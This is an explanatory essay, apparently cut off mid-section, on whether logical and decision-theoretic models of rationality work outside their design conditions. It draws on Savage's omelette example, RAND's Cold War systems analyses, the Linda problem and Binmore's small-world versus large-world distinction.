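# Do logical and rational-choice models of intelligence work outside the conditions they were built for?

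## The deductive and decision-theoretic models and the conditions they assume

Most formal ideas about thinking well draw on two bodies of mathematics, logic and decision theory. Logic studies deduction, or which conclusions must be true if certain other statements are true. Decision theory, which economists usually call rational choice theory, studies which option a person should take, given what she believes and wants. The entry on rationality in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science traces the logical tradition to Gottlob Frege and Bertrand Russell, more than a century ago, and treats rational choice as an extension of the mathematics of probability. Economists, psychologists, philosophers and computer scientists have borrowed from both.

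Correct deduction from true premises guarantees a true conclusion, and choosing by expected utility (explained below) guarantees consistent preferences. These guarantees hold only if the problem has certain features, such as a complete list of the possible situations and available options. These features are the model's design conditions. The same encyclopedia entry concludes that formal models of rationality cover only narrow, well-defined domains, and that they have largely failed to capture everyday reasoning, with its analogies and background knowledge. Whether that is right depends on the design conditions, which are easiest to see in very small examples.

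### Deduction

A deduction starts from premises, statements that the reasoner takes as given, and applies rules that permit steps from statements of one form to a statement of another. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Normative Status of Logic*, someone looking for Ann is sure that she is either in the museum or at the concert, then learns from a reliable source that she is not in the museum, and concludes that she is at the concert. This inference uses disjunctive syllogism, the rule that permits concluding B from "A or B" and "not A". The rule applies whatever statements A and B are, which is what logicians mean when they say that the inference holds in virtue of its form.

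An argument is valid if its conclusion is true in every case in which all its premises are true. This argument can be checked by listing the cases. Ann might be only in the museum, only at the concert, at both (impossible in fact, but the form of the premises allows it) or at neither. The premise that she is in the museum or at the concert rules out "neither". The premise that she is not in the museum rules out two more, leaving only the case in which she is at the concert. Validity is not evidence that the premises are true. If the informant lied and Ann is in the museum, the argument is still valid, but its conclusion is false.

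Classical logic is also monotonic, meaning that adding a premise never removes a conclusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Non-monotonic Logic* expresses this using Cn(Γ), the set of everything that follows from the premises Γ. If φ is in Cn(Γ), then φ is also in Cn(Γ ∪ Γ′) for any extra premises Γ′. This follows from the definition of validity. A new premise can only rule out cases in which the original premises were all true, and the conclusion is still true in every case that remains.

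Suppose the searcher now reads that the organisers called off the concert, so Ann cannot be there. With that as a third premise, there is no case in which all the premises are true, and so none in which they are true and "Ann is at the concert" is false. That statement therefore still follows. Its denial follows for the same reason, and so does every other statement. A sensible person would instead give up one of her beliefs, perhaps that Ann was going to one of the two places. Harman (1984), in *Logic and Reasoning*, argued that logical principles have no exceptions but the matching rules for changing one's beliefs do, since it is sometimes better to abandon a premise than to accept what follows from it. He added that every belief has endless trivial consequences, and nobody should clutter her mind with them. Steinberger, in *Consequence and Normative Guidance*, accepts that devising a logic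 and devising a theory of reasoning are separate enterprises, but argues that a suitable "bridge principle" can still link logical consequence to what a person ought to believe.

Much ordinary inference is non-monotonic, meaning that new information can undermine a conclusion even when every original premise remains true. Suppose Ann usually goes to the Friday concert and today is Friday. We can conclude that she is probably there. If a friend then mentions that Ann broke her leg this morning, both premises are still true, but the conclusion no longer follows. *Non-monotonic inference* (Encyclopedia of Language and Linguistics, 2005) describes such conclusions as provisional. Deduction therefore suits situations where the reasoner already has all the relevant premises, or at least premises that no later information will make her want to qualify.

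### States, acts and consequences

People often have to act when their premises do not settle the question. Starting from this problem, the statistician Leonard Savage set out in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1972, first published in 1954) to extend logic with further principles as acceptable as those of logic itself. He thought the extension should concern choices between acts, since people ultimately want a criterion for action.

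His model has three ingredients. A state is a description of the world "leaving no relevant aspect undescribed", and exactly one state is the true one. A consequence is anything that may happen to the person. An act attaches a consequence to each state, so that two acts with the same consequences in every state count as one. Two sets of numbers go on top. The probability of a state measures the person's confidence that it is the true one, and the probabilities of all the states add up to 1. The utility of a consequence measures how much she values it. For an act A and states s₁ to sₙ, the expected utility is

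EU(A) = P(s₁) × u(A, s₁) + P(s₂) × u(A, s₂) + … + P(sₙ) × u(A, sₙ)

where u(A, s) is the utility of what A leads to in state s. The recommendation is to choose the act for which this sum is largest.

In Savage's own example, a cook making an omelette has five good eggs in a bowl and must either use or waste a sixth, unbroken egg. He can break it into the bowl, break it into a saucer first to inspect it, or throw it away. Savage described the six possible consequences in words, without numbers, so the figures here are only illustrative. Suppose the cook thinks the egg is good with probability 0.9.

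| Act | Egg good (0.9) | Egg rotten (0.1) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break into bowl | six-egg omelette: 6 | no omelette, five good eggs destroyed: −5 | 4.9 |
| Break into saucer | six-egg omelette, saucer to wash: 5.5 | five-egg omelette, saucer to wash: 4.5 | 5.4 |
| Throw away | five-egg omelette, one good egg destroyed: 4 | five-egg omelette: 5 | 4.1 |

The sum for the bowl is 0.9 × 6 + 0.1 × (−5) = 4.9. The saucer has the highest sum, 5.4, but it is the best choice only because the cook does not know the state of the egg. If he knew, he would use the bowl for a good egg and the bin for a rotten one.

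Compared with using the saucer, breaking the egg straight into the bowl saves the cook half a unit of washing-up if the egg is good and leaves him 9.5 units worse off if it is rotten. The bowl is therefore better only if the probability of a good egg is above 0.95, or odds of 19 to 1. Throwing the egg away beats the saucer only if that probability is below 0.25, so the saucer is the best choice anywhere between those two figures. The model works best in cases like this, where the cook can be quite vague about his estimate of 0.9 and still get a definite answer.

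The minus sign in the table has no meaning by itself. Doubling every utility and adding ten would not change the ranking. Only the relative sizes of the differences matter, as with degrees on a thermometer.

### The axioms behind the numbers

The theory derives utilities from preferences. In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that if a person's preferences among gambles with known probabilities satisfy a few axioms, then there is a utility function for which she always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* gives one version of these axioms. Completeness requires that, of any two options, she prefers one or is indifferent between them. Transitivity requires that if she likes P at least as well as Q, and Q at least as well as R, then she likes P at least as well as R. Independence requires that mixing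 the same third prospect into two options, in the same proportion, doesn't change how she ranks them. For example, a cook who prefers using a saucer to using a bowl should still prefer the saucer when a coin toss will first decide whether he cooks at all. Continuity rules out any option being infinitely better than another.

Savage derived probabilities as well as utilities from preferences, and Bradley (2014), in *Decision Theory*, credits him with the first rigorous derivation of both together. Gaifman and Liu (2017), in *A simpler and more realistic subjective decision theory*, describe the resulting representation theorem as the goal and culmination of his system. The theorem shows that a person who satisfies the axioms chooses as if she were weighing utilities by probabilities, but not that she actually does so.

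Some of the axioms are more secure than others. For transitivity, Savage relied mainly on introspection. Whenever he noticed that he preferred f to g, g to h and h to f, he felt as uncomfortable as if he had contradicted himself, and on reflection he found that he no longer held one of the three preferences. Another argument for transitivity is the money pump, in which a trader repeatedly takes money from someone with cyclic preferences. For independence, Savage gave the example of a businessman considering whether to buy a property before a presidential election. The man would buy if he knew that the Republican would win, and also if he knew that the Democrat would, so he should buy without knowing who will win. Savage called this the sure-thing principle. It is hard to dispute in this example, but observed choices have led theorists to develop alternatives to expected utility that give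 up independence, including prospect theory and regret theory.

Completeness looks like the weakest of these conditions. Bradley denies that rationality requires it, because people often cannot compare two options or have no need to, and sometimes they should not, for instance when decisive information is on its way. The best defence he finds is a more modest requirement, that a person should be able to fill in the missing preferences later without contradicting the ones she already has. Savage considered allowing gaps but guessed that this would be unproductive. His guess may have been reasonable for his egg example, but it is less so for unfamiliar situations, since people are least likely to have ranked options they have never met before.

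### What the cook supplied beforehand

Before the cook multiplied anything, he was given a list of states, a list of options, a set of values, and the knowledge that nothing else mattered.

Savage considered a cook who does not know whether one rotten egg will spoil a six-egg omelette. His remedy was to use four states, one for each combination of whether the egg is rotten and whether a rotten egg would spoil the omelette. With the figures above, if the cook gives even odds that the omelette would survive a rotten egg and values a surviving omelette at 5, the expected value of using the bowl rises from 4.9 to 5.4, the same as using the saucer. The first table's result therefore depended on a question that the table left out. Savage thought that refining the states in this way would work "in the greatest generality". It does work for any question the cook can formulate, but Bradley objects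 that a person may be unable to conceive of all the relevant contingencies, let alone weigh them, in which case they cannot refine the states to include them.

The states must also be independent of the act. Breaking an egg does not make it rotten, so the same probability, 0.9, can be used in all three rows. Policies, however, often change the probabilities of the states. One of Bradley's examples is a plan to hand out free condoms to reduce disease, which might encourage more sexual activity. An analyst who treated the level of sexual activity as a state, with the same probability under every policy, would ignore this effect, which is the main worry about the plan.

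The cook also supplied the options. Savage acknowledged that "break into bowl" was really several acts, since the cook could plan to have toast if the egg was bad, or to take the family to a restaurant. Expected utility ranks the acts on the list but does not produce new ones. Suppose the cook remembers that stale eggs tend to float. If the test were perfectly reliable and free, he would use the good eggs and discard the bad, for an expected utility of 5.9. This fourth option would improve on the best act in the table by as much as the difference in expected utility between the saucer and the bowl.

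The decision-theoretic model requires a consequence to be worth the same in whichever state it occurs. Savage pictured someone who must buy either a bathing suit or a tennis racket before a picnic without knowing whether there will be water nearby. The consequence of buying the racket has to be something like sitting on a shadeless beach with a new racket while one's friends swim, not simply owning the racket, because the racket's value depends on the place. Bradley replies that people do not naturally describe their problems this way. Even the price of a bus ticket matters more in a month with an unexpected medical bill. A buyer may also know every technical fact about a Porsche and a Ferrari and still not know whether speed matters more to her than safety. A utility can express her best judgement, but the formula does not help her form it.

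The cook must also know that nothing else matters, and no cell of the table records this. If a guest is allergic to eggs, the calculation comes out the same. Bradley limits the theory's claim to what someone should choose once they have framed a problem as a table of states and consequences. The theory doesn't require them to frame it that way. The omelette problem is what Savage called a small world, a problem narrow enough for a person to survey in advance, and the cook has to do that survey.

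### Four meanings of "the model generalises"

The claim that logic or expected utility holds far beyond the conditions it was built for might mean any of four things. It might mean that the model describes how people behave, or that following it is good advice. It might mean that the model sets the standard of rationality for judging reasoning, regardless of what people do or what advice helps them. Or it might mean that an engineer could use the model as a design for an intelligent machine. Arguments about generality often switch between these claims, and evidence for one can be irrelevant to another.

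The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on bounded rationality uses arithmetic to distinguish a normative standard from a description of how people reason and from prescriptive advice. Peano's axioms, a short list of principles about counting and induction, determine which answers are right in full arithmetic. They do not describe how a child adds, and no sensible teacher would start a lesson with them. The teacher needs to know which answers are right and also a good deal about children. A correct standard can therefore be useless as a description of how people think and as a guide to teaching them.

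Savage used his postulates mainly to check his own decisions for consistency. He considered logic a "crude but sometimes handy" psychological theory, since people plainly make elementary mistakes, and he regarded his postulates the same way. The many laboratory findings that people violate logic, probability theory and the axioms of choice therefore do not refute him. Nor do correct predictions of behavior support his postulates as a standard for making decisions.

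A model can describe behaviour well without showing how to build something that behaves that way. Milton Friedman argued in 1953 that economists may treat people as if they maximised utility while ignoring the causes of what they do. Such a model of shoppers might forecast sales very well, but an engineer who wanted to build an artificial shopper would learn almost nothing from it about the mechanisms needed.

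In chess, the minimax rule gives a clear standard for the best move but not a workable procedure for finding it. The rule is to choose the move whose worst outcome, against the best replies, is as good as possible. Herbert Simon, who coined the term "bounded rationality" for reasonable behaviour with limited information and computing power, pointed out that applying the rule in full would mean evaluating more positions than there are molecules in the universe. The problem is well defined, because the rules of chess specify the states, moves and values, but it is intractable, meaning that no one can compute the best answer in feasible time.

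Large language models have impressive verbal reasoning abilities. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, these abilities do not appear to rest on any formal theory of reasoning, but emerge from training neural networks on vast amounts of text. Engineers can evidently build systems that do a good deal of reasoning without designing them around the deductive or decision-theoretic model. Logic still provides the standard for judging whether the deductions these systems produce are valid.

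### Logical omniscience and a digit of pi

The clearest example of a standard that can be bad advice is logical omniscience, the assumption that a reasoner knows everything that follows from what she already believes. In deduction, Cn(Γ) contains every consequence of the premises Γ, whether the proof takes one line or a thousand pages. This is harmless if Cn(Γ) is only a catalogue of what follows, but it is a very strong assumption that a person knows everything in it.

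In decision theory, the assumption follows from how states are defined. A mathematical truth holds in every state, because no consistent description of the world makes it false, so it has probability 1, while a mathematical falsehood holds in no state and has probability 0. Savage noticed that his ideal person could not be uncertain about any decidable mathematical proposition, and that someone who believed everything the axioms of mathematics imply could state the ten-thousandth digit of pi on demand.

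Savage later turned this into a bet, in a 1967 article quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry. A person must risk money on a remote digit of pi. Suppose the prize for naming it is £10 and computing it would take £50 worth of her time. The obvious choice is to guess, which is worth £1 to her if she treats the ten digits as equally likely. But under the theory, the correct digit has probability 1 and the others have 0, so only naming the correct digit maximises expected utility. To comply fully, she would have to compute it, which would leave her £40 worse off. Savage commented that some departures from the theory are inevitable and some even laudable.

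The philosopher Ian Hacking observed that the problem with pi arises for logical consequence in general. For example, in the theory's sense, a chess player who knows the rules already has all the information she needs to play perfectly.

Theorists have tried several repairs. The statistician I. J. Good imagined an accomplice who knows the digit and withholds part of what he knows. The bettor can then coherently assign equal probabilities, but they express uncertainty about the accomplice rather than about mathematics. Others keep omniscience as the ideal and measure how far a person's probabilities fall short of it. Neither repair determines how long the bettor should keep calculating. Savage considered treating calculation as another act, with its own benefits and drawbacks, but he suspected that any formal attempt would lead to "fruitless and endless regression", since working out whether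 a calculation is worth doing is itself a calculation that takes time.

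## How models of narrow scope became a general standard of reason

Savage never offered his theory as a guide to every decision, and he expected it to fail when applied to a remote digit of pi. According to *The rationality wars* (Gigerenzer, 2024), he regarded it as a norm only for small worlds like the omelette problem, and von Neumann and Morgenstern did not present their axioms as a norm at all. By the 1970s, however, psychologists were using the same body of theory to mark ordinary people's judgements right or wrong. Gigerenzer, a psychologist, has opposed that practice for decades and describes his history as the view of "a contestant, not an observer". Some of his account differs from the records of the people he writes about.

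The founders helped widen the scope of these models. American Heritage's *Scientists At War* describes how von Neumann began with poker, where the best bet depends on what the other players do, and came to think that buyers and sellers depend on each other in the same way. In 1944 he and Morgenstern suggested applying their theory to economics and to social conflict in general. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, their axioms and Paul Samuelson's work on revealed preference (inferring what people want from what they choose) turned economists' attention from reasoning to choice. An economist who studies only choices can apply the same model to a shopper and a government, because it no longer matters how either reaches a decision.

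### From depth charges to a science of warfare

In the spring of 1941 British aircraft were attacking German U-boats and damaging very few. Crews set their depth charges to explode 100 feet down, on the assumption that a U-boat's crew would spot the aircraft two minutes before the attack and could dive that far. The physicist P. M. S. Blackett and his colleagues found from combat records that this was true on average but a poor basis for choosing the depth. Once a boat had dived 100 feet, the pilot could no longer tell where it was and almost certainly missed. He could hit boats whose crews noticed him late, but these had reached only about 25 feet. The scientists recommended setting the charges to 25 feet, and results improved so much that captured U-boat crews thought the British had a powerful new explosive.

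This was close to an ideal problem for a formal model because everyone agreed on the aim, there were only a few depth settings to choose from, and the scientists could check their reasoning against records of past attacks. The British called this work operational research. Wohlstetter (1968), in *Theory and Opposed-Systems Design*, describes its wartime form as finding the best use of existing organisations and equipment for near-term goals. After the war, analysts began to compare forces that did not yet exist. The aims might change, and an opposing government would respond to whatever the analysts chose.

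Much of this later work took place at RAND, which began in 1946 as a division of Douglas Aircraft under contract to the Army Air Forces and became an independent non-profit in 1948. In 1947 John Williams, who led its mathematicians, argued that wartime successes with "small, isolated components of the theory of warfare" suggested treating the entire subject the same way. *The Cold War, RAND, and the generation of knowledge, 1946-1962* (Hounshell, 1997) describes the goal as a science of warfare that would optimise the performance of the whole Air Force.

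Williams's inference is weak. The wartime problems could be solved partly because they were small and isolated. The statistician Samuel Wilks, an adviser to RAND, saw this difficulty early. At a planning meeting in December 1946, he urged RAND to stay close to hard data on weapons and their physical effects, because each step away from the data would add uncertainty to the results. Olaf Helmer, a RAND mathematician, wanted methods for making decisions under uncertainty that took behaviour and context into account. The group ended up closer to Helmer's position, and Hounshell credits that decision with some of RAND's most outstanding research. But the analysts kept running into what they called the specification problem. They had to say what they were optimising and whether it was the right thing to optimise, and they could not be sure that optimising was possible for something as large and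 changeable as a nuclear war.

### Two studies of bombers

Edwin Paxson led RAND's first large systems analysis, his name for this kind of study. His team finished it soon after the 1949 discovery that the Soviet Union had tested an atomic bomb. They evaluated more than 400,000 configurations of bombers and bombs to find the one that would do the most damage per dollar in a single strike on the Soviet Union. The answer was a huge fleet of cheap, mass-produced, Second World War-type aircraft carrying atomic bombs. Hounshell calls the study a debacle. Air Force officers, almost all of them pilots, hated it because they wanted a bomber that would far outperform existing ones.

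The officers' dislike is a weak argument against the calculation, since cheap aircraft might have been the right choice and an analyst should be willing to tell pilots so. More seriously, the team did not account for how little fissile material the United States had. A very large fleet is of limited use without bombs to carry, and comparing another 400,000 configurations would not have revealed the omission.

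RAND's next large study, on air defence, also failed to produce a workable general approach, and RAND decided to concentrate on component problems where the gains might be large. Albert Wohlstetter, a former mathematical logician, led the study of one such problem, where to base the bombers. Hounshell thinks this study influenced Air Force policy more than any other RAND systems study up to 1962.

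Wohlstetter and Rowen (1952), in *Campaign Time Pattern, Sortie Rate, and Base Location*, defended an early stage of the work, in which they had compared the cost of bombing the Soviet Union from the United States and from bases overseas. One of their measures was the cost per sortie, which is one mission by one aircraft. Bombers based near their targets can fly more sorties a month, which makes each sortie cheaper. This advantage disappears if the whole war consists of a single strike, because no aircraft flies twice. Wohlstetter and Rowen therefore also calculated the costs without the sortie rate. The table gives the cost of three systems based in the United States as a multiple of the cost of keeping B-47 bombers overseas.

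| System based in the United States | Sortie rate counted | Sortie rate ignored |
|---|---|---|
| B-52s, refuelled in the air | more than 10 | more than 4 |
| B-52s, refuelled at overseas bases | a little under 5 | under 2 |
| B-47s, refuelled at overseas bases | about 2.5 | about 1 |

In the first row, refuelling in the air from American bases is far more expensive on either assumption, so it can be rejected without settling how long the war would last. The comparison in the third row depends entirely on the length of the war. If the sortie rate does not matter, the two systems cost the same, and Wohlstetter and Rowen concluded that they had "no clear economic grounds for choice". Paxson's assumption of a single strike would have decided this comparison before anyone did a calculation. Wohlstetter and Rowen also noted that the timing of the campaign might matter little in choosing between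 aircraft but a great deal in choosing between bases, so a simplification that is harmless in one problem can be seriously misleading in another.

They wrote that neither cost measure captured exactly what they wanted, and that a fuller calculation of the campaign would be only as relevant as its assumptions. Where they did draw a firm conclusion, they had chosen assumptions that worked against it. For example, they assumed that bombers refuelled by tankers flew in a straight line and never waited for a rendezvous, while bombers refuelled on the ground had to make a detour. Refuelling in the air still cost $8.6 million a sortie, compared with $2.3 million on the ground.

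The finished report, *Selection and Use of Strategic Air Bases* (Wohlstetter, Hoffman and colleagues, 1954), considered the distances from each base to the targets, to the best entry points into enemy defences, to its sources of supply, and to the places from which the enemy could attack it. Improving one of these distances can worsen another. A base close to the target extends the bombers' reach, but the enemy may also be able to attack it easily and destroy the bombers on the ground. The report's first stated objective was to analyse "how to look at bases", and its second was to apply that analysis to the bombing force of 1956 to 1961.

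Hounshell attributes the success of RAND's later studies to their narrower problems. That is probably a large part of the explanation, but Wohlstetter's team also treated their criterion of success as provisional, which Paxson's team apparently did not. An outline of RAND's *Systems Analysis Versus Systems Design* lists maximising a single performance parameter as too narrow a criterion, and warns that broader ones can be empty. It recommends that analysts think of their work as "constructive, not judicial", meaning that they should design better options as well as rank the existing ones. Wohlstetter likewise recalled that inventing new operations and equipment had been crucial in the most successful studies. In its follow-up study of 1954, RAND proposed its measures for protecting bombers as adequate and as better than no protection for the same budget, but not as optimal.

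Wohlstetter still used mathematical optimisation, and he acknowledged that it required fixing the values of many variables in advance. He also said how long the results would hold. His team's design for the 1950s relied on having enough warning of an attack to respond, and they foresaw that faster weapons would make this inadequate in the early 1960s.

Two studies are a small sample, and influence on policy does not prove that the advice was correct. Hounshell also warns that the fame of the base study has distorted RAND's history. He compares writing about RAND based on this one study to describing an elephant from its tail.

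### The case for and against "Cold War rationality"

*How Reason Almost Lost Its Mind* (Paul Erickson, Judy Klein, Lorraine Daston and colleagues, University of Chicago Press, 2013), the best-known account of this period, argues that a network of American scholars, foundations and military leaders promoted a new view of rationality. The publisher summarises this view as "optimizing, formal, algorithmic, and mechanical". A rule of this kind should give the same answer whoever applies it and in any context. Gigerenzer, drawing on the book, writes that advocates of this view hoped a computer could apply such rules, and that they came to see uncertainty and intractability as obstacles to reason, alongside older ones such as passion and ignorance.

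There is good evidence of an ambition to make these models a general standard of reason. The mathematician Warren Weaver told social scientists at a 1947 RAND conference that he assumed everyone there was devoted to "the rational life". In *Games and Decisions* (1957), Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa imagined an executive who foresees every contingency and writes down what to do in each, so that a clerk or a machine can run the plant from then on.

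It is harder to show that the leading theorists believed they had achieved this. Daniel Ellsberg, who worked on nuclear strategy, argued in 1961 that Savage's axioms were questionable as norms. Morgenstern pointed out that errors in an antiballistic missile system were inevitable. Williams was enthusiastic about game theory, but he realised that it needed numbers for people's values that mathematicians could not supply, and he persuaded RAND to hire economists and social scientists. Gigerenzer himself calls the Cold War rationalists their own harshest critics. Wohlstetter called it a "legend" that studies like his depended on game theory, and said they had made little or no use of it. He had a reputation to protect, but the 1952 memo supports his description of how cautiously his group used its models.

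Hounshell does not deny that RAND overreached, but in his chronology it gave up its general theory of air warfare in the early 1950s. Systems analysis spread through the Pentagon and into civilian social policy in the 1960s, after RAND had made its name with more restricted studies. *Cost/Effectiveness*, an article in Air & Space Forces Magazine, traced the expertise of Defense Secretary Robert McNamara's staff to RAND. Officials in the 1960s may therefore have repeated a mistake that some of the analysts had already made and learned from. The political scientist Chalmers Johnson was harsher. He argued in an article for the History News Network that most RAND analyses were formal and deductive, with little concrete research into how societies function, and that its conclusions on the Third World and counterinsurgency during the Vietnam War were notably wrong-headed.

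Gigerenzer retells a story from the philosopher John Searle that illustrates the problem. During the Vietnam War, Searle tried to persuade a friend, a high Pentagon official with a doctorate in mathematical economics, that bombing North Vietnam was a mistake. The friend drew two curves on a blackboard and said that where they crossed, the marginal utility of resisting equalled the marginal disutility of being bombed. The friend concluded that the enemy would have to give up at that point, assuming only that they were rational. Searle published this anecdote in 2001, decades after the event, and did not name the official, so it is poor evidence of how the Pentagon made its decisions.

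The argument on the blackboard fails even if North Vietnam's leaders were rational in the economist's sense, because that kind of rationality puts almost no limit on what people value. If the leaders cared enough about winning, the curves might cross only at a level of bombing that the United States would never reach, or not cross at all. The official needed to know what the leaders wanted, and he could not derive that from the axioms. North Vietnam fought on until American forces withdrew in 1973, and its leaders could have been maximising expected utility throughout.

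### Friedman's two moves

While RAND was narrowing its problems, Milton Friedman was removing limits on the theory in economics. He argued in 1953 that people behave *as if* they maximise utility, so economists did not have to show that anyone calculates. He proposed to judge a theory by whether its predictions are good enough for the purpose, or better than those of rival theories. This test is reasonable for some purposes, such as forecasting sales. But it supports the theory only if the predictions are good, and Gigerenzer complains that economists have seldom tested their models on data they had not used to fit them.

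Friedman also rejected the distinction that the economist Frank Knight had drawn in 1921 between risk, where the probabilities are known or knowable, and uncertainty, where nobody can put numbers on events. He argued that "we may treat people as if they assigned numerical probabilities to every conceivable event".

Savage's theorem gives Friedman's claim some support. Suppose a trader has no statistics on what copper will cost in twenty years, one of John Maynard Keynes's examples of an uncertain matter. She may still be willing to bet on it at some odds and not at others, and if her preferences satisfy the axioms, those choices fix a probability. A lack of agreed probabilities therefore does not by itself refute the theory. Gigerenzer objects that Friedman answered only the easier half of the problem. A person who knows all the possible states but not their probabilities faces what decision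 theorists call ambiguity, as with a slot machine whose odds the owner keeps secret. In the harder case, which Gigerenzer calls uncertainty, she cannot list all the states. Friedman's wording does not cover this case, because people do not assign a probability, even implicitly, to an event that no one has conceived of.

Together, the two moves left economists with few occasions to set the theory aside. It did not matter whether people calculated, and if people had no probabilities, economists could proceed as though they did. But neither move gives any reason to think that people *ought* to maximise expected utility. If a model is meant only to predict choices, someone who chooses differently has shown that its prediction was wrong but has not made a mistake.

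### Linda and the axioms as a norm for everyone

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman drew the opposite conclusion from such failures. In their heuristics-and-biases programme, they compared people's judgements with logic, probability theory and the axioms of choice. When judgements departed from these norms, Gigerenzer says, Tversky and Kahneman blamed the human mind and never the norms. He finds it ironic that they criticised rational choice as a description of behaviour but took it more seriously as a norm than many economists did.

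Tversky and Kahneman's most famous example, from 1983, describes a woman called Linda in a way that suggests she is a feminist and not a bank teller. Participants then judge which is more probable, that Linda is a bank teller or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. Most choose the second. But everyone who is both a bank teller and a feminist is a bank teller, so the second statement cannot be more probable than the first. Tversky and Kahneman called this error the conjunction fallacy.

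The link between the conjunction rule and decision theory is easiest to see with bets. Suppose one ticket pays £10 if Linda is a bank teller, and another pays £10 if she is a bank teller and a feminist. The first ticket wins whenever the second does, and it also wins if Linda is a bank teller but not a feminist. Nobody has a reason to prefer the second ticket, whatever they believe about Linda. The conjunction rule therefore looks like a requirement on everyone, not just a convention among statisticians.

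Other writers soon suggested that the fallacy might affect more important judgments. The cognitive scientist Nancy Kanwisher speculated in 1989 that it might distort debates on American security policy by leading people to give extreme scenarios too much weight. The philosopher Stephen Stich worried about its effect on people's estimates of the chance of a nuclear reactor failure.

Psychologists had viewed human judgement more favourably only a few years before. In 1967 Cameron Peterson and Lee Roy Beach reviewed 110 articles and concluded that the laws of statistics were a good first approximation to how people draw inferences. By 2020 their review had received 479 citations, while Tversky and Kahneman's 1974 article, which reached the opposite conclusion, had received more than 15,000. These counts measure how widely each view spread, not whether it was right. Gigerenzer thinks a change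 in method explains part of the disagreement. In an experiment that Tversky ran with his supervisor Ward Edwards in 1966, each of the 24 participants could learn from 1,000 trials with a physical random device. Later studies mostly used short written problems that took minutes to answer and gave participants no chance to learn from experience.

Gigerenzer mainly objects to the norm used to judge people's answers. Many statisticians, including Richard von Mises and Jerzy Neyman, held that probability applies to frequencies in a series of cases and not to a single event such as Linda's occupation. He argues that psychologists may interpret probability differently but should not call others wrong for not sharing their interpretation. He adds that "probable" in everyday English can mean plausible or supported by evidence, and the popular answer about Linda may be sensible in that sense. The fallacy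 largely disappears when the experimenter asks how many of 100 people like Linda are bank tellers and how many are both bank tellers and feminists.

Kahneman and Tversky replied in *Psychological Review* in 1996. According to Gigerenzer, their opponent, they defended their norms, continued to blame people's minds for the errors, and called his position "normative agnosticism". That charge has some force, because the conjunction rule only requires comparing two descriptions of the same case. Most doubts about whether single events have numerical probabilities therefore don't undermine the rule. For example, someone who refuses to put a number on tomorrow's weather should still not think a thunderstorm with hail more likely than a thunderstorm.

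The objection about wording is harder to answer, because participants who took "probable" to mean "plausible" broke no rule of probability. The frequency results are evidence that people understand that a part cannot be larger than the whole, which counts against treating the fallacy as a fixed defect of the mind. But they do not show that everyone who chose the feminist bank teller read the question differently. Some may have made a mistake that the frequency wording helps people avoid.

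In 2002 the philosophers Richard Samuels, Stephen Stich and Michael Bishop called the dispute the "rationality wars" and thought that the two camps differed mainly over how often people reason badly. Gigerenzer replies that the camps disagree about what counts as reasoning badly. He seems to be right about the Linda problem, because both camps could agree on how people answer each version of the question and still disagree about whether the common answer to the original version is an error.

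## Small worlds and large worlds

How widely expected utility theory applies depends a good deal on what counts as a small world. Savage defined one world as smaller than another if it ignores some of the distinctions between the other's states. A cook who cares only about the one brown egg in a dozen has a world of two states, good and rotten. The world of all twelve eggs has 4,096 states, and the brown egg is rotten in 2,048 of them. The smaller world merges these states into two without leaving any out. By this definition, any world that a person can reason about is small compared with a more detailed one.

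Most later writers use "small world" in an absolute sense, for any problem that a person can survey in advance, like the omelette problem. In a large world, the person cannot list all the relevant states, options or consequences. Bloch (2007), in *Comment on "Making Decisions in Large Worlds" by Ken Binmore*, observed that Savage's distinction is hardly formal or precise. Gorazda (2021), in *Can we remain rational in the large world*, treats it as a matter of degree, so that a model of rationality works better the more small-world features its environment has. That fits most practical cases. For example, a shop's weekly milk order is closer to the omelette problem than a decision to go to war is. But not knowing which listed state is true is still a different problem from having a list that omits the true state.

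### Risk, ambiguity, uncertainty and intractability

*On the Foundations of Decision Theory* (Binmore, 2017) gives the example of a gambler who wins if a fair die shows three or less. She faces risk, because she knows the six states and the probability of each. If someone tells her that the result is odd, her chance of winning rises to two in three. She can confirm this by rolling the die several thousand times and ignoring the even numbers.

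The standard example of ambiguity, where a person knows the possible states but not their probabilities, is an urn that Daniel Ellsberg described in 1961. In one version, the urn contains 10 red balls and 20 that are black or white in an unknown proportion. If the prize is the same for drawing red or black, people usually bet on red. Someone who would also choose red over white cannot be using a single set of probabilities. Red has a probability of one third, so black and white would each need a probability below one third, but their probabilities must add up to two thirds.

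Binmore thinks Ellsberg's problem is about as small as a world can get. Drechsler (2012), in *Rationality, decisions and large worlds*, disagrees and counts ambiguity as incompatible with Savage's small worlds, because Savage's theory gives a person exactly one probability for each event. They apply different tests, since anyone can list the three colours but the list does not fix their probabilities. The experiments also suggest that some participants don't respond to the urn as described. Binmore cites several studies, including one of his own, that found little aversion to ambiguity when the experimenters took care to keep the setting small. He thinks the crucial step is to remove any suspicion that the experimenter is manipulating the draw, because a participant who suspects this is considering a state that is not in the experimenter's table.

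Under uncertainty, the list of states is incomplete. Binmore points out that nobody would blame Isaac Newton for not considering that a photon might be in two places at once. Newton could not have given this any probability because he had no such hypothesis. Drechsler distinguishes this kind of uncertainty from option uncertainty, where a person knows the states but cannot attach a single consequence to each. For example, a patient may know exactly which illness she has but not what an untested drug will do to her. Savage's remedy for the cook, adding more states, would help the patient only if she can say what the drug's effects might be.

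Chess is intractable but involves none of these problems. Binmore says a game is a small world almost by definition, yet Savage wrote that playing chess by his principle was utterly beyond human power. Both are right, because the rules specify the whole problem but nobody can examine every possible line of play. More computing speed improves play in chess, but it would not have helped Newton think of the photon.

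### Binmore's argument

Binmore uses the distinction to argue against the view that maximizing expected utility is the only rational way to decide in every situation. On that view, people should revise their probabilities using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability in light of evidence.

He starts by pointing out that the axioms guarantee coherence, meaning that a person's beliefs and preferences agree with one another, but not accuracy. Suppose Alice feels lucky at roulette and bets as if red had a probability of 0.6. If all her other bets fit that number, she satisfies the axioms just as well as someone who bets at the true odds. Physicists, by contrast, keep both quantum theory and relativity because each predicts accurately in its own domain, even though they know the two are inconsistent where they overlap.

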